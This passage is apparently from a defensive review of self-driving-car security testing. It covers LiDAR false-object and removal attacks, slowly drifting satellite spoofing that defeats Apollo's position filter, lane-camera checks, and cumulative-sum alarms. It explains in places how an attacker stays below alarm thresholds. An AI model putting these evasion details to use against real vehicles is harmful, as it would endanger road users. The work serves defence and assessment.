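Hallyburton and colleagues also attacked a version of Apollo 7.0 that combines camera and LiDAR data. They ran it in CARLA, where the simulated vehicle responds to what it perceives, and used two attacks that need no knowledge of the scene.

In the first case, the lane was clear. Apollo planned a straight path through it without an attack, but braked hard when the false object was present. In the second case, a car was stopped in the lane ahead. Apollo normally stopped behind the car, but drove into it under reverse replay.

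These two cases are better evidence of harm than any percentage from recorded data, because the false data went through the whole chain to the brakes. They are weaker evidence of how often harm occurs, because Hallyburton and colleagues give neither the number of runs nor a success rate, and report no Apollo results for the other three attacks. The attack program also intercepted the simulator's data on its way to Apollo instead of running on a real LiDAR's processor, where it would have had less computing power and the same deadline for every packet.

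They attribute the lack of hardware tests to the price of LiDARs, which is more than $30,000 for a common 32-beam model and $75,000 for a 64-beam one. Some LiDARs now cost a few hundred dollars, so this reason is less convincing. A laboratory could at least test whether the attacks would run on a cheap sensor's own processor.

### Where the percentages mislead

The safety test on recorded scenes could not detect the error that object removal causes. A note to the results explains that the test counted only cases in which the vehicle perceived danger and the road was safe. Removing a car causes the opposite error, in which the vehicle perceives a clear road and the danger is real. The collision in Apollo suggests how serious this error can be. Object removal looks like the least dangerous of the five attacks, with 5 to 14% of scenes unsafe, but these low rates are almost no evidence of how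 dangerous it is.

The same omission affects both replays and the line-of-sight shift. These three attacks cause missed tracks as well as false ones, so their true effect on safety is greater than the table shows. The recorded data includes labels for the real objects, so an assessor could recover part of the missing count by counting every object that is dangerously close and has no track. But human drivers usually avoided getting that close, so most recorded scenes contain few such objects, and a proper test needs scenes that are dangerous from the start.

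The test exaggerates the danger in another respect, because it counts a scene as unsafe if even one frame is unsafe, and a KITTI frame lasts a tenth of a second. A planner may ignore such a brief warning or brake so lightly that passengers hardly notice. An assessor would learn more from how long the false danger lasts and how much braking it would cause than from a yes or no for each scene.

The attacks could also have been stronger. Hallyburton and colleagues used the same settings in every run, with minimal tuning, and point out that an attacker could adjust them in advance or during the drive. An attacker could also start a replay when a mistake would matter most, such as at a junction. A vehicle that passes this test has therefore withstood only a fixed attack.

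Finally, recorded data cannot show how a vehicle's response to an attack would change what happens next. If a false car appears in a KITTI scene, the recorded vehicle still follows its original path, and every later frame shows the view from that path. A real vehicle would brake, which would change its view of the scene and its distance from the traffic behind. A recorded scene cannot show whether braking would end the danger or cause a rear-end collision.

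### Do newer detectors do better?

PointPillars dates from 2019 and Faster R-CNN from 2015, so a carmaker could reasonably object that its own networks are better. *ATLAS* (Zhang, Panse and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on this question by testing nine LiDAR detectors published between 2021 and 2026. It simulates attacks in real driving sequences from the Waymo Open Dataset. The attacker uses a laser outside the vehicle and knows nothing about the detector. Each attack lasts 32 frames, or 3.2 seconds.

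The table shows five of the nine. Ordinary accuracy is a standard score out of 100. The false-object column shows results for the densest false cars at a fixed place on the road, and the last column shows results for the widest removal attack.

| Detector | Ordinary accuracy | False cars accepted | Real cars lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| CenterPoint, one frame | 65.7 | 32% | 77% |
| LoGoNet, camera and LiDAR | 68.6 | 37% | 68% |
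| CenterPoint, four frames | 69.1 | 45% | 59% |
| MSF, eight frames | 74.4 | 54% | 54% |
| PTT, 32 frames | 74.9 | 50% | 50% |

The more accurate detectors generally lost fewer real cars but accepted more false ones. Adding a camera did not help LoGoNet reject false cars. Using a more accurate detector therefore does not defend against the false-object attack, and may make the attack easier.

Zhang, Panse and colleagues suspect that a common training method teaches networks to accept cars that do not fit their surroundings. To give a network more examples, engineers copy cars from one recorded scene and paste them into another, even where a real LiDAR could not have seen them. The evidence for this suspicion is indirect. The researchers added a module that records which parts of the scene were occupied and compares them with the current frame. It slightly reduced the losses from removal,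 but one detector then accepted more false cars in most settings. Training the same network with and without pasted cars would test the suspicion directly.

Part of the better detectors' advantage against removal may come from their ordinary accuracy. The cars counted as lost include those that a detector would have missed without an attack, because the success rate isn't adjusted for those misses. They also include cars that the detector found but placed too inaccurately, since a box had to overlap the true one by 70%.

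The benchmark also shows why ordinary accuracy scores are a poor way to detect attacks. MSF's score fell only from 74.4 to 74.1 in the setting where it accepted 54% of the false cars, because one false car per scene hardly affects an average over thousands of real ones.

Persistence also mattered for detectors that combine several frames. In one removal test, the four-frame version of CenterPoint lost about 47% of the targets when only the current frame was false and about 90% when all four were. When the current frame was genuine again but the other three were still false, the rate fell to about 15%. A test that falsified only the current frame would have missed nearly half of the effect. The quick recovery suggests that an attacker has to keep removing the car from the data to keep it hidden.

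These results show that newer detectors remain vulnerable, but they cover only detection, so they don't show how many of the false cars would become tracks or make a vehicle brake.

### Testing the whole vehicle

Few researchers have tested complete systems. In their survey, Zhang and colleagues found that only 4 of 59 attacks on object detection or localization had been tested against sensor fusion. *The Next Frontier in AV Security* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026) reviewed 48 studies of attacks on perception and found that most used recorded data or simulation and only some included physical tests. It also lists a bias towards short-term evaluation among the main gaps. The study by Hallyburton and colleagues is therefore unusually thorough for its field, despite its faults.

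Newer work places the attack inside a running simulation. *Seeing is Deceiving* (2025) describes tests in CARLA in which a mirror misleads the LiDAR of a simulated vehicle. At each step, the software uses the mirror's size, tilt and distance from the LiDAR to calculate how many false points the sensor would report, so the false data change if the vehicle brakes. The formulas come from physical measurements. The study first checks that the simulation reproduces results from real tests, then varies the conditions more widely than a test track would allow. An assessor could use the same order of work for malicious code in a sensor, although that is a different kind of attack.

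A wider test should also include attacks that don't change objects' shapes. Zhang and colleagues tried two on nuScenes data, using a fusion detector from 2022 or later and separate tracking and prediction software. In the first, they changed a nearby car's label to "motorcycle" for half a second. The tracker dropped the car's track and started a new one for the motorcycle, but the new track was too short to use for prediction. In the second, they delayed the LiDAR data by one second, and the detector missed a vehicle 10 m ahead. They demonstrated each attack only once, so the results don't give a success rate for either.

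For a complete vehicle, the most informative scenes require a decision, for example because a car has stopped, a pedestrian steps out or a vehicle merges from the side. The assessor should also include empty roads, where the right decision is to do nothing. Running each scene with and without the attack, and starting the attack at different moments, covers both kinds of safety error. The assessor should record collisions, the smallest distance to any real object and the hardest braking, along with the false and missed tracks that explain them.

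The number of runs limits what such a test can prove. If 30 runs under attack produce no collision, the true collision rate could still be almost 10%, at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, an assessor needs about 300 runs without a collision. Even then, the result would apply only to the attacks and scenes in the test.

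## Testing position estimates against slowly drifting satellite signals

In the usual design, object detection finds obstacles, and only the position estimate shows whether the vehicle is still in its lane. A vehicle that detects every object correctly can therefore still steer off the road if its position estimate is wrong.

### Why combining sensors was expected to work

A self-driving car typically gets its position from three sources. A satellite receiver is accurate to centimetres with corrections from ground stations, but atmospheric delays and reflected signals can make it less accurate. LiDAR map matching is also very accurate, except in rain or fog or where the map is out of date. Inertial sensors update the estimate between the other readings. Baidu's Apollo receives one satellite position, five map matches and 200 inertial readings every second.

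The Kalman filter that combines these readings should defeat an attacker who transmits false satellite signals. It rejects a large false offset. After a small one, five map matches pull the estimate back before the next satellite reading.

Shen, Won and colleagues (2020), in *Drift with Devil*, tested this expectation on Apollo's filter. Using a recorded four-minute drive, they searched for the false readings that would push the estimate farthest within ten seconds. In 76% of the ten-second windows, these readings could not move the estimate 0.895 m, the distance at which, by their calculation, a car would leave a local road. In 14%, the estimate moved more than 2 m. Because the search picked the most harmful reading one step at a time, it may have missed sequences that would move the estimate farther.

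### How the satellite input takes over

In those 14% of windows, the error grew exponentially, and the filter eventually rejected the LiDAR map matches as outliers. The cause is how the filter sets its weights.

Suppose satellite readings have a standard deviation of 0.10 m, and the filter rejects any reading that differs from its prediction by more than about twice the expected spread. If the filter's own uncertainty is 0.03 m, it accepts a false offset of up to about 0.20 m, which moves the estimate by less than 2 cm. If its uncertainty is 0.10 m, it accepts an offset of up to 0.28 m, which moves the estimate by up to 14 cm.

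If the map matcher is also uncertain at that moment, its corrections are weak, and part of the error remains when the next false reading arrives. Eventually the estimate is so far off that the filter rejects correct map matches as outliers. The attacker then controls every absolute position the filter still accepts, so the error has no upper limit. Given two minutes, the attack reached even a 10 m deviation in more than 91% of attempts on average.

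The statistics support this explanation. The odds of a take-over were about 21 times higher when the filter's uncertainty was large at the start, and about 12 times higher when the map matcher reported a large uncertainty. On an artificial drive without sensor noise, the same search never moved the estimate more than 0.076 m. A defender who tests only in a simulator without sensor noise would therefore approve a filter that fails on a real road.

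### What the attacker could see from outside

The attacker in this study drives behind the car and measures its position in the lane, but cannot see the filter, its uncertainty or the map matches. The attacker infers the missing information from the car's steering. Because the controller steers against any shift in the estimate, a visible drift towards the lane line suggests that the filter is giving the satellite input a lot of weight.

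The attacker therefore keeps the false offset small, waits for this sign and only then increases it. On the Apollo drive, this took the car off the road in 98% of attempts. The rate fell to 10% when the attacker did not wait for the sign and to 14% when the attacker did not increase the offset.

Malicious code inside the satellite receiver could probably detect the same sign without a second car, because the genuine positions would show the car moving sideways. Such an attacker would closely resemble the attacker inside a LiDAR.

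The attacker can also practise on other cars of the same model, for example by hiring robotaxis, and stop each trial before the car strays noticeably. In a simulation using drives recorded by one research vehicle, this preparation took an average of 42 trips of 90 seconds, or about an hour in total. Each round of trials consisted of 40 trips, so the search must nearly always have ended after the first round. Preparation might take longer on other drives.

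### How often the attack succeeded, and how fast

Shen, Won and colleagues used six recorded drives. Apollo's developers recorded one in California. The other five, three on local roads and two on motorways, come from the KAIST Complex Urban dataset. For their main results, they assume that the attacker can sustain the attack for two minutes.

| Test | Left the road | Entered the oncoming lane |
|---|---|---|
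| Six drives, best settings for each | 97–100% | 91–98% |
| KAIST drives, settings chosen on other drives | 84.2% | 80.7% |
| Apollo drive, with the car's steering response | 97.0% | 93.9% |
| Apollo drive, with three times the normal spoofing error | 84.3% | 74.2% |
| Apollo drive, random false positions | 3.7% | 0.2% |

Two minor figures differ within the paper. The lowest rate for the oncoming lane is 91.3% in the abstract but 91.1% in the detailed results. The average time to success is under 35 seconds in the introduction but under 30 seconds in the results, with a standard deviation of about 25 seconds.

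The first row of the table overstates how well a real attacker would do, because it reports the best of 180 combinations of settings, chosen after trying them all on the same drive. The second row is closer to what a real attacker could expect.

The percentages also don't mean that 98% of drives are vulnerable. For the Apollo drive, they match 97 and 96 successes from 99 starting points, and satellite readings arrive a second apart. Two-minute attacks that start a second apart cover almost the same stretch of road, so many of them probably exploited the same weak moment.

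The KAIST drives did not include the map that Apollo's matcher needs, so the researchers substituted a matcher that always reported the true position with a fixed, typical uncertainty. They argue that this made the attack harder. They are probably right, but a real matcher sometimes reports a lower uncertainty than the typical value, and its corrections would then be stronger.

In a driving simulator running the complete Apollo software, the attacked car hit a road barrier in one scenario and a stop sign in another. Nobody transmitted false signals to a real self-driving car, because of the cost and legal restrictions. But false satellite signals do occur outside the laboratory. The paper cites an investigation that counted 9,883 incidents affecting 1,311 civilian vessels in Russia since 2016.

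The attack also succeeded every time on two other filters, which were designed for general robotics. This result is weak evidence about cars, because those filters were more than a metre off even without an attack, and random false positions defeated them in 73 to 97% of attempts.

### What later work changed

In August 2025, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, in *The Ghost Navigator*, repeated the 2020 attack on an Apollo recording, with added errors in the false positions. It took the car off the road in 59.5% of attempts and into the oncoming lane in 45.5%, compared with 84.3% and 74.2% in the original test with tripled errors. The lower rates suggest that the attack's success depends heavily on conditions, but because the set-ups differ, they are not a clean failure to reproduce the original result. In a further test, two of the best combinations of settings from 2020 never succeeded.

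The paper's own attack starts when the car accelerates or cruises at speed. Under the same errors, it succeeded in 82.0% and 73.5% of attempts, after an average of 16.6 and 21.8 seconds, and no successful attack took longer than 32 seconds. The paper also reports rates of 85 to 100%, measured by repeating the attack 100 times at the point where it had worked best. These rates show how reliably the attack works at that point, but they don't show how much of a drive is vulnerable.

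The two studies disagree about whether the car's motion affects the attack. The 2020 analysis found no significant link between the inertial readings and take-overs. In the 2025 simulations, which had no sensor noise, the filter relied more on satellite positions as acceleration increased. The same false offset caused a deviation about 45% larger at 15 m/s than at 1 m/s, with little further increase at higher speeds. That effect is moderate compared with that of uncertainty, but large enough to include in a test.

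Zhang, Cheng and colleagues also made a real vehicle running Apollo hit the kerb. The test confirms that the steering follows the false position estimate. However, they inserted the false positions in software and drove at only 1 to 4 m/s, so higher speeds and real radio signals remain untested.

### What carries over from drones

Many drones combine satellite positions with data from inertial sensors and sometimes from cameras or LiDAR that track their movement. According to the survey by Zhang and colleagues, self-driving cars instead compare what they sense with a detailed map, because they need to know their position to within a lane. If the satellite receiver is a drone's only source of absolute position, an attacker doesn't have to wait for a take-over. When Shen, Won and colleagues removed the map matcher from Apollo's filter, the error grew exponentially even on the noise-free drive.

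An attack on such a drone therefore works on a car only while the car has no usable map match. The same caution applies to the attack by Khazraei and colleagues, which led simulated cars off course using only false satellite positions and no model of the vehicle's physics. An attack that needs no model is easier to prepare, but a second source of absolute position can still correct the error.

Defences carry over less well from drones to cars. Some drones compare their sensor readings with the motion that their commands should have produced. This can detect deviations of 5 to 10 m, but 1 to 2 m is enough to endanger a car. In *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023), Shen, Luo and colleagues tested one such defence, SAVIOR, on recorded car drives and found that it did only slightly better than guessing. They suspect that a car's motion on real roads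 is too hard to model with the precision this defence needs.

### A drift test for the defender

The test needs recorded drives with real sensor noise and a simulator in which the car responds to its own position estimate. Engineers can add noise recorded from the vehicle's sensors to the simulator.

The engineers should degrade the other sources before they falsify the satellite input. They should test the map matcher with an outdated map, in rain, and on long stretches with few landmarks. They should vary its actual error and its reported uncertainty separately, because the filter gives more weight to the satellite input when the matcher reports low confidence, even if the matcher is accurate. Some runs should start with the filter in an uncertain state, for example after a period of poor reception. The engineers should test each of these conditions at several speeds, and with the car pulling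 away and leaving a bend.

The false drift should range from slow enough to take ten minutes to reach the edge of the road to fast enough for the filter to reject it at once. It should go to both sides and start at many different moments. Some runs should hold the offset steady and increase it only when the filter's logged uncertainty has risen. This gives the simulated attacker better information than a following car would have, so the results will tend to overstate the risk. The receiver calculates speed from the same signals, so the false speed should match the false position.

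Testing with random errors is a poor substitute for testing with a directed drift, as the 3.7% in the table shows. Chebolu, Mallick and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Prioritizing Stealthy Source-Manipulation Threats Against Multi-Source Anomaly Detectors*, found the same problem in data from an industrial hydraulic rig. One alarm caught 82.8% of random changes to a single channel. Yet for 64.7% of the combinations of channels and tasks they examined, a small, coordinated change could alter the result while barely changing the alarm's input. They also calculated which combinations the alarm monitored least well. Checking those first found a median of four failures in ten checks, while checking in random order found a median of none. The method has not been shown to work on vehicles, but it could help to decide which sources to degrade together.

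For each reading, the log should contain the value, the reported uncertainty, the weight the filter gave it, and whether the filter accepted it. It should also contain the filter's own uncertainty, the car's true position, its offset from the lane markings, and the time of every alarm. The clearest sign of a takeover is a long run of rejected map matches while the filter keeps accepting satellite positions.

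A run fails if the car's true position crosses a lane line before the car has detected the problem and responded safely. For a centred car, the distance to the line is half the difference between the widths of the lane and the car, so a 2.0 m wide car in a 3.5 m lane has 0.75 m on each side. Shen, Won and colleagues calculated a much smaller distance for local roads, 0.295 m. They also calculated that a car on a local road would leave the road after moving 0.895 m sideways and enter the oncoming lane after 2.405 m. On motorways, these distances were 1.945 m and 2.855 m.

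If the filter rejects correct map matches for several seconds, the run should count as a warning even if the car stays in its lane, because a longer attack might have succeeded. If the car also leaves its lane in the corresponding run without false signals, the filter is too inaccurate for the test to measure security. The engineers should report how many separate weak periods they found and what share of starting points led to failure.

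### Lane markings as a check

A camera that detects lane markings measures the car's sideways position in its lane, which is almost exactly what this attack falsifies. Many cars already use such cameras for lane keeping, but fully self-driving systems generally don't use them for positioning, because the cameras show where the car is in its lane and not where it is on the map.

Shen, Luo and colleagues compared the two sideways positions and added up the differences over time. They tested this check on 562 attacks from four recorded drives, using the most effective settings for the 2020 method. The check detected all 562 before the car touched a lane line and raised no false alarms. Without an attack, the two positions never differed by more than 0.6 m.

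Four drives are too few to establish a false-alarm rate for everyday use, where markings may be worn, covered by snow or missing at junctions. The camera's response to the attack was also calculated, by adding the car's deviation to lane positions from normal driving. A real camera might lose the markings as the car turned away from them. Missing markings would have mattered little on the recorded roads, because only 15 of 1,813 attack starting points led to a successful attack where the road had no markings.

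Detection alone did not stop the attacks. On one motorway drive, more than 75% of them still reached their goal when the car braked but kept steering by the false position. None did when the car also used the lane markings to steer while stopping. In a car park, a small self-driving vehicle with this defence stopped within 0.1 m of the lane centre at 2 and 4 m/s. Without it, the researchers had to press the emergency stop. An attacker who deceives the camera at the same time could in theory defeat the check, but would have to know in advance where the filter will be weak to place a false marking there.

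### Authenticated satellite signals

The 2020 attack was possible because civilian satellite signals carried no proof of their origin. Cryptographic authentication lets a receiver reject forged signals. Shen, Won and colleagues warned that it required major changes to satellites and receivers, and that an attacker could still record and replay genuine signals. Other defences check the signal's strength or direction, but more advanced transmitters can evade some of these checks.

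Authentication also protects only the path from the satellite to the receiver. It does not stop malicious code from changing the position after the receiver has checked the signal, but the lane camera would still show the car drifting. An assessor should therefore repeat the drift test with false positions inserted after the receiver, even if the vehicle uses authenticated signals.

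## Setting alarms that add up evidence, and planning the response

Engineers can also use the log of a drift test to choose an alarm, by running several alarms over the same residuals and seeing which would have gone off in time. A slow attacker keeps each reading unremarkable, but over enough readings even a small shift can add up to more than noise would produce.

### Three ways to use the same residuals

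The simplest alarm compares each residual with a threshold and then forgets it. A windowed alarm counts how many of the last thousand readings, say, crossed the threshold, and goes off if there were too many. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, keeps a running total:

> *S*(*k*) = max(0, *S*(*k*−1) + *r*(*k*) − *b*)

Here *r*(*k*) is the latest residual, usually its absolute value, and *b* is an allowance slightly above the residual's normal average size. In ordinary driving, more is subtracted than added overall, so *S* keeps falling back to zero. If the residuals stay larger than normal, *S* climbs until it passes a threshold.

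Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, warn that if the allowance is too small, *S* grows until it causes a false alarm, however high the threshold is. They give a method for setting the allowance and threshold to reach a chosen false-alarm rate. Unless two alarms are set to the same false-alarm rate, comparing them may only show that one was more sensitive.

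The quantity an alarm adds up matters as much as the length of its memory. An alarm based on the size of residuals treats +0.05 m and −0.05 m alike. A steady bias pushes all residuals in the same direction but hardly changes their size, so it is easiest to detect in their signed average. The formula also works if *r* keeps its sign and a second sum covers bias in the opposite direction.

In the drift example, the residual has a standard deviation of 0.10 m, the gain is 0.1, and ten readings arrive every second. The table shows how many readings it takes for the expected total to reach three standard deviations above normal, and how large the position error is by then.

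| What the alarm adds up | Shift of half a deviation | Shift of a tenth of a deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Readings beyond the 1% threshold | 890 readings, 4.5 m | 18 hours |
| Squared residuals | 288 readings, 1.4 m | 5 hours |
| Signs only (+1 or −1) | 61 readings, 0.31 m | 1,420 readings, 1.4 m |
| Signed residuals | 36 readings, 0.18 m | 900 readings, 0.9 m |

A defender has a realistic chance only in the last two rows. The usual form of the cumulative sum, which adds up sizes, would detect the half-deviation shift only after the car had left its lane.

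Counting signs discards information about how large each residual was. This helps when the noise has heavy tails, because a huge residual counts no more than a small one. With the heavy-tailed noise used earlier (Student's t with three degrees of freedom), the sign count needs 30 readings to detect the half-deviation shift, fewer than the signed sum.

Bonczek and Bezzo (2020), in *Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks*, start from the same observation that a hijacker has to push the readings in one direction. Their detector, however, squares and combines the residuals, which discards that direction. It adds +1 or −1 to a running sum depending on whether the result is above or below a reference value, such as the normal median, and monitors how often the sum reaches a limit. With a limit of 3 and the median as reference, this normally happens once every 12 readings.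 If a single signal shifted by half a standard deviation, it would happen about once every 10, which is a much weaker clue than the signs of the residuals would give.

Attackers can also evade sign tests. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) derives the worst attack against a randomness test combined with a size threshold. The attacker pushes some readings as far as the threshold allows and balances them with readings just on the other side of zero. The signs then look random, but the average is still biased, so a signed sum would show the attack. *Detection of Hidden Attacks on Cyber-Physical Systems* (2021) describes a monitor that checks both size and sign for patterns that random noise would not produce.

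### Why a slower attack gains more before the alarm

In the drift example, the position error equals the gain multiplied by the sum of all the shifts. To move the car 0.9 m with a gain of 0.1, the attacker needs shifts that add up to 9 m, however they are spread out. The signed sum measures this total, but it also contains noise, which grows with the square root of the number of readings. After 36 readings, the noise in the sum has a standard deviation of 0.6 m. After 900 readings it is 3 m, so a total of 9 m is only three standard deviations. If the attacker halves the shift in each reading, the sum therefore takes four times as long to reach three standard deviations, and the position error is twice as large by then.

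Three standard deviations is too low a threshold for an alarm that runs all day. A single check exceeds it by chance 0.27% of the time, so an alarm that checks a new block of 36 readings every 3.6 seconds would give a false alarm about every 22 minutes. If the alarm instead kept one running sum, never reset it, and checked it after every reading, noise alone would eventually push the sum past the threshold.

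The next table uses a signed cumulative sum with an allowance of a quarter of a standard deviation and a higher threshold. The attacker again shifts every residual by half a standard deviation. The figures come from a standard approximation for independent, bell-curve residuals.

| Average time between false alarms | Readings until the alarm | Position error by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 65 | 0.32 m |
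| 1,000 hours | 120 | 0.60 m |
| 100,000 hours | 157 | 0.78 m |

Each tenfold reduction in false alarms requires about 18 more readings, which adds 0.09 m of error. That is a small increase, but real residuals may be correlated. If the correlation between successive residuals is 0.5 and halves with each further reading, the noise in their sum has three times the variance it would have if they were independent. The 36 readings in the first table then become 108, and the error grows from 0.18 m to 0.54 m.

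The allowance causes a harder problem because it has to be larger than the small bias that a crosswind, a sloping road or a slightly crooked sensor can give the residuals without any attack. An attacker who stays below the allowance is then very hard to detect. If the alarm in the table is set to give one false alarm every 1,000 hours, it would take about nine hours on average to detect a shift of a tenth of a standard deviation, which moves the car 0.9 m in 90 seconds. Reducing the allowance to a twentieth of a standard deviation shortens the delay to four minutes, but by then the error is 2.4 m.

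No setting of this alarm catches the tenth-deviation attack before the vehicle leaves its lane at an acceptable false-alarm rate. A trustworthy position fix every 20 seconds does, because the attack gains only 0.2 m between corrections. Cumulative alarms therefore work best for limiting attacks of moderate speed, while stopping the slowest ones requires an absolute reference.

Evidence of an attack can also disappear. Once the filter has absorbed a constant false offset, the residuals return to normal although the car is still in the wrong place, and *S* falls at the rate of the allowance. A window that has moved past the unusual residuals contains no trace of the attack. The vehicle should therefore store any unusual peak in *S* as well as its current value.

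The same applies across drives. Suppose an attacker applies the shift of a tenth of a standard deviation for only 450 readings per drive. Each drive gives 2.1 standard deviations of evidence, which is easy to dismiss, but four such drives together give 4.2. A vehicle that clears its sums when switched off loses this evidence, so it should at least save the average signed residual of each drive.

### Counting the alarms in the Ohio State tests

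Ud din and Ahmed called an attack stealthy if no monitor's alarm rate exceeded 3%, which is the 1% normal rate plus a margin of two percentage points. That margin is wide for a detector that counts alarms over time. Over the 9,600 attacked readings, a 1% rate would give 96 alarms, but CANet, one of the neural-network detectors, raised about 202 (2.1%). If the alarms were independent, the normal count would have a standard deviation of about 10, and 202 would be overwhelming evidence of an attack.

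But readings a millisecond apart are not independent, and alarms probably come in bursts. With bursts of 10 alarms, the standard deviation rises to about 31, and a count of 202 is still more than three standard deviations above the expected number. With bursts of 100, it rises to about 98, and a count of 202 is unremarkable.

The 1% rate also wasn't measured on the single lane change, the manoeuvre under attack. The thresholds came from the two recorded manoeuvres, and the study gives no attack-free alarm rate for the lane change. If that rate were 2%, CANet would have shown nothing unusual, whereas if it were 0.5%, the attack would have quadrupled the alarms. The results therefore show that the attack evades these alarms one reading at a time, but not whether counting alarms over time would detect it. Finding out would require an attack-free run of the same manoeuvre with the times of all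 alarms.

By contrast, the residual monitor's rate was lower, at 0.3%, or about 29 alarms instead of 96. An alarm for unusually low counts might have gone off.

In the October study, Ud din and colleagues claim stealth only against tests of the residual's size, including windowed counts and cumulative sums of size. According to their own theory, the attack shifts the residual's average, which a signed sum measures, but they did not test one. The residual was also suspiciously small under attack. Its squared and scaled value averaged 2.21, compared with 3.01 normally. If successive values were independent, this shortfall would add up to three standard deviations within about 84 readings, or less than a tenth of a second.

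The low value may well come from the generated signal being too smooth. It probably has little to do with the harm, because a version of the attack trained only to stay hidden hardly moved the car and averaged 2.09. Defenders should check for residuals that are too small, since this takes almost no effort, but they should not rely on the check, because an attacker could perhaps make the signal less smooth by adding noise.

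### The worst damage an undetected attack can do

Detection rates are little help in judging an alarm against an attacker who adapts. If the defender lowers the threshold, the attacker weakens the attack enough to stay undetected, so the detection rate for such attacks is always zero. In *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues (2016) instead calculate the largest deviation an undetected attacker can cause per unit of time at each threshold, and plot it against the average time between false alarms. One alarm is better than another if it allows a smaller deviation for the same average time between false alarms.

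In the drift example, suppose the attacker knows everything, including the noise, and can set every residual exactly. Against a single-reading alarm with a 1% false-alarm rate, they can hold each residual just below 2.58 standard deviations and push the car 0.9 m in 3.5 seconds. Against a cumulative sum of residual sizes with an allowance of 0.9 deviations, they can make one larger initial jump but must then stay at 0.9 deviations. Pushing the car the same distance then takes about 10 seconds. All these residuals have the same sign, so a signed sum would detect the attack after about a dozen readings.

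Urbina and colleagues compared alarms on a room-sized water-treatment plant, on recorded traffic from a large working water facility, and in a simulation of power-grid frequency. Alarms based on cumulative sums generally allowed less damage than single-reading tests, which most earlier research had used. The exception was in the simulation, when thresholds were so low that false alarms came less than about 2.4 seconds apart.

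In the plant, the attacker reported a water level that rose more slowly than the real one, and the tank overflowed once the difference reached 0.3 m. The researchers ran 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes each. A single-reading alarm prevented a spill only with very many false alarms, whereas the cumulative sum did so with about one every 170 minutes. That interval is based on only about three false alarms in an eight-hour run, so it could easily be wrong by a factor of two.

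The prediction model mattered as well as the alarm. In another part of the plant, the attacker tried to make the water acidic enough to damage the equipment. This took over five minutes against the best prediction model and less than three against two simpler ones. On the facility's data, a model that used a second, closely related signal allowed less damage than one that used the attacked signal alone. Better predictions make the normal residual smaller, so the attacker has less noise to hide in. A designer who has already chosen a cumulative sum may therefore gain more from improving the model than from tuning the threshold further.

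This measure assumes that the attacker never sets off the alarm. An attacker who may set it off at the normal rate can do more damage. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) states that such attacks can cause arbitrarily large deviations unless the system has other checks. A yes-or-no alarm counts a reading that is 0.3 m off and one that is 30 m off as one alarm each, so the attacker can make the few readings that set it off as false as they like. A filter that ignores wildly wrong readings prevents this.

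### Monitors built for vehicles

*SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) applied these ideas to a drone and a model car. The software uses the known equations of motion for each type of vehicle and learns the remaining constants, such as the drone's mass, from recorded trips. An extended Kalman filter, the version for nonlinear systems, predicts each sensor's next reading. A separate cumulative sum for each sensor adds up the size of its prediction errors.

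In sudden attacks, the alarm went off 0.2 seconds after the drone began receiving false satellite positions, and 0.1 seconds after a false camera image shifted the model car's line by 0.5 m. The alarm used about 5% of the drone's processor time and 2 to 3% of the car's.

Quinonez and colleagues also compared SAVIOR with an earlier monitor from *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, which combined a linear model with a fixed time window. In drone tests, SAVIOR detected nearly all attacks with a false-alarm rate below 2%, while the earlier monitor needed a rate of about 40% to detect as many. When a hidden attack falsified the altitude for 20 seconds, the drone crashed with the earlier monitor. With SAVIOR, it drifted only slightly and returned to its height afterwards. SAVIOR changed both the model and the alarm, so the comparison does not show how much of the improvement came from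 the cumulative sum.

Hidden attacks still moved the drone off course. In the strongest of them, every residual after the first sits exactly at the allowance. SAVIOR adds up the sizes of the residuals and ignores their signs, so it cannot distinguish this pattern from random scatter, whereas a sum that kept the signs could. *Securing Platooning Vehicles* demonstrates that small, persistent attacks on single sensors get past monitors like SAVIOR, and proposes checking whether the readings from different sensors are consistent with the same physical world.

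Tests by Shen, Luo and colleagues on recorded drives showed that the results carry over poorly to full-sized cars. Disturbances can also cause false alarms. In Quinonez and colleagues' simulations, a sudden wind gust set off the drone's alarm because the controller compensated for the wind but the prediction didn't account for it. Adding a wind sensor fixed this. For a car, a trailer or a steeply banked curve could have a similar effect.

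Later monitors rely more on learning. *AVMON* (Abdo, Bin Malek and colleagues, 2024) combines learned rules about how a vehicle responds to its controls with a prediction of the residual. In their October study, ud din and colleagues found that the neural-network detectors that used only the altered signal did worst, and they conclude that defences should check consistency between signals. That advice fits the evidence, but they could also have run a simpler experiment using a signed sum of the residuals they already had.

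### False alarms across a fleet

A false-alarm rate that seems tiny for one reading can be unworkable for a fleet. Urbina and colleagues point out that a rate such as 0.1% means little unless you know how often the system makes a decision and how common attacks are. They recommend stating the time between false alarms instead.

Take an invented fleet of 1,000 cars that each drive ten hours a day, or 10,000 hours in total.

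| Average time between false alarms per car | False alarms in the fleet |
|---|---|
| 1 hour | 10,000 a day |
| 1,000 hours | 10 a day |
| 100,000 hours | 1 every ten days |

If each car runs 20 such alarms on different signals and their false alarms are unrelated, these numbers are 20 times higher. If a real attack happens once a year, even ten false alarms a day mean about 3,650 for every true one. An operator who has to check each alarm will soon stop taking them seriously.

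The fleet also supplies the data to set the threshold. To show with 95% confidence that a car has less than one false alarm per 1,000 hours, engineers need about 3,000 hours of attack-free driving without an alarm, which this fleet collects in less than a day. To show less than one per 100,000 hours, they need about 300,000 hours, which takes a month. Testing the threshold on this data is better than trusting the bell curve, which is least reliable for the rare, large totals that determine the threshold. The data should include winter, heavy rain and worn tyres, because engineers can learn little about these conditions from a month of summer driving. They should also consider that some of the recorded driving may have been under attack.

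### What the vehicle does after an alarm

An alarm protects people only if the vehicle responds to it, and the harm a mistaken response could do determines how sensitive the alarm can be. Urbina and colleagues suggest judging an automatic response by its effect when the alarm is false. In earlier work, some of them switched a control system to predictions alone whenever they detected a sensor attack. They then concentrated on making sure that switching on a false alarm could never make the system unsafe.

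| Response | What the vehicle then relies on | Cost of a false alarm | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
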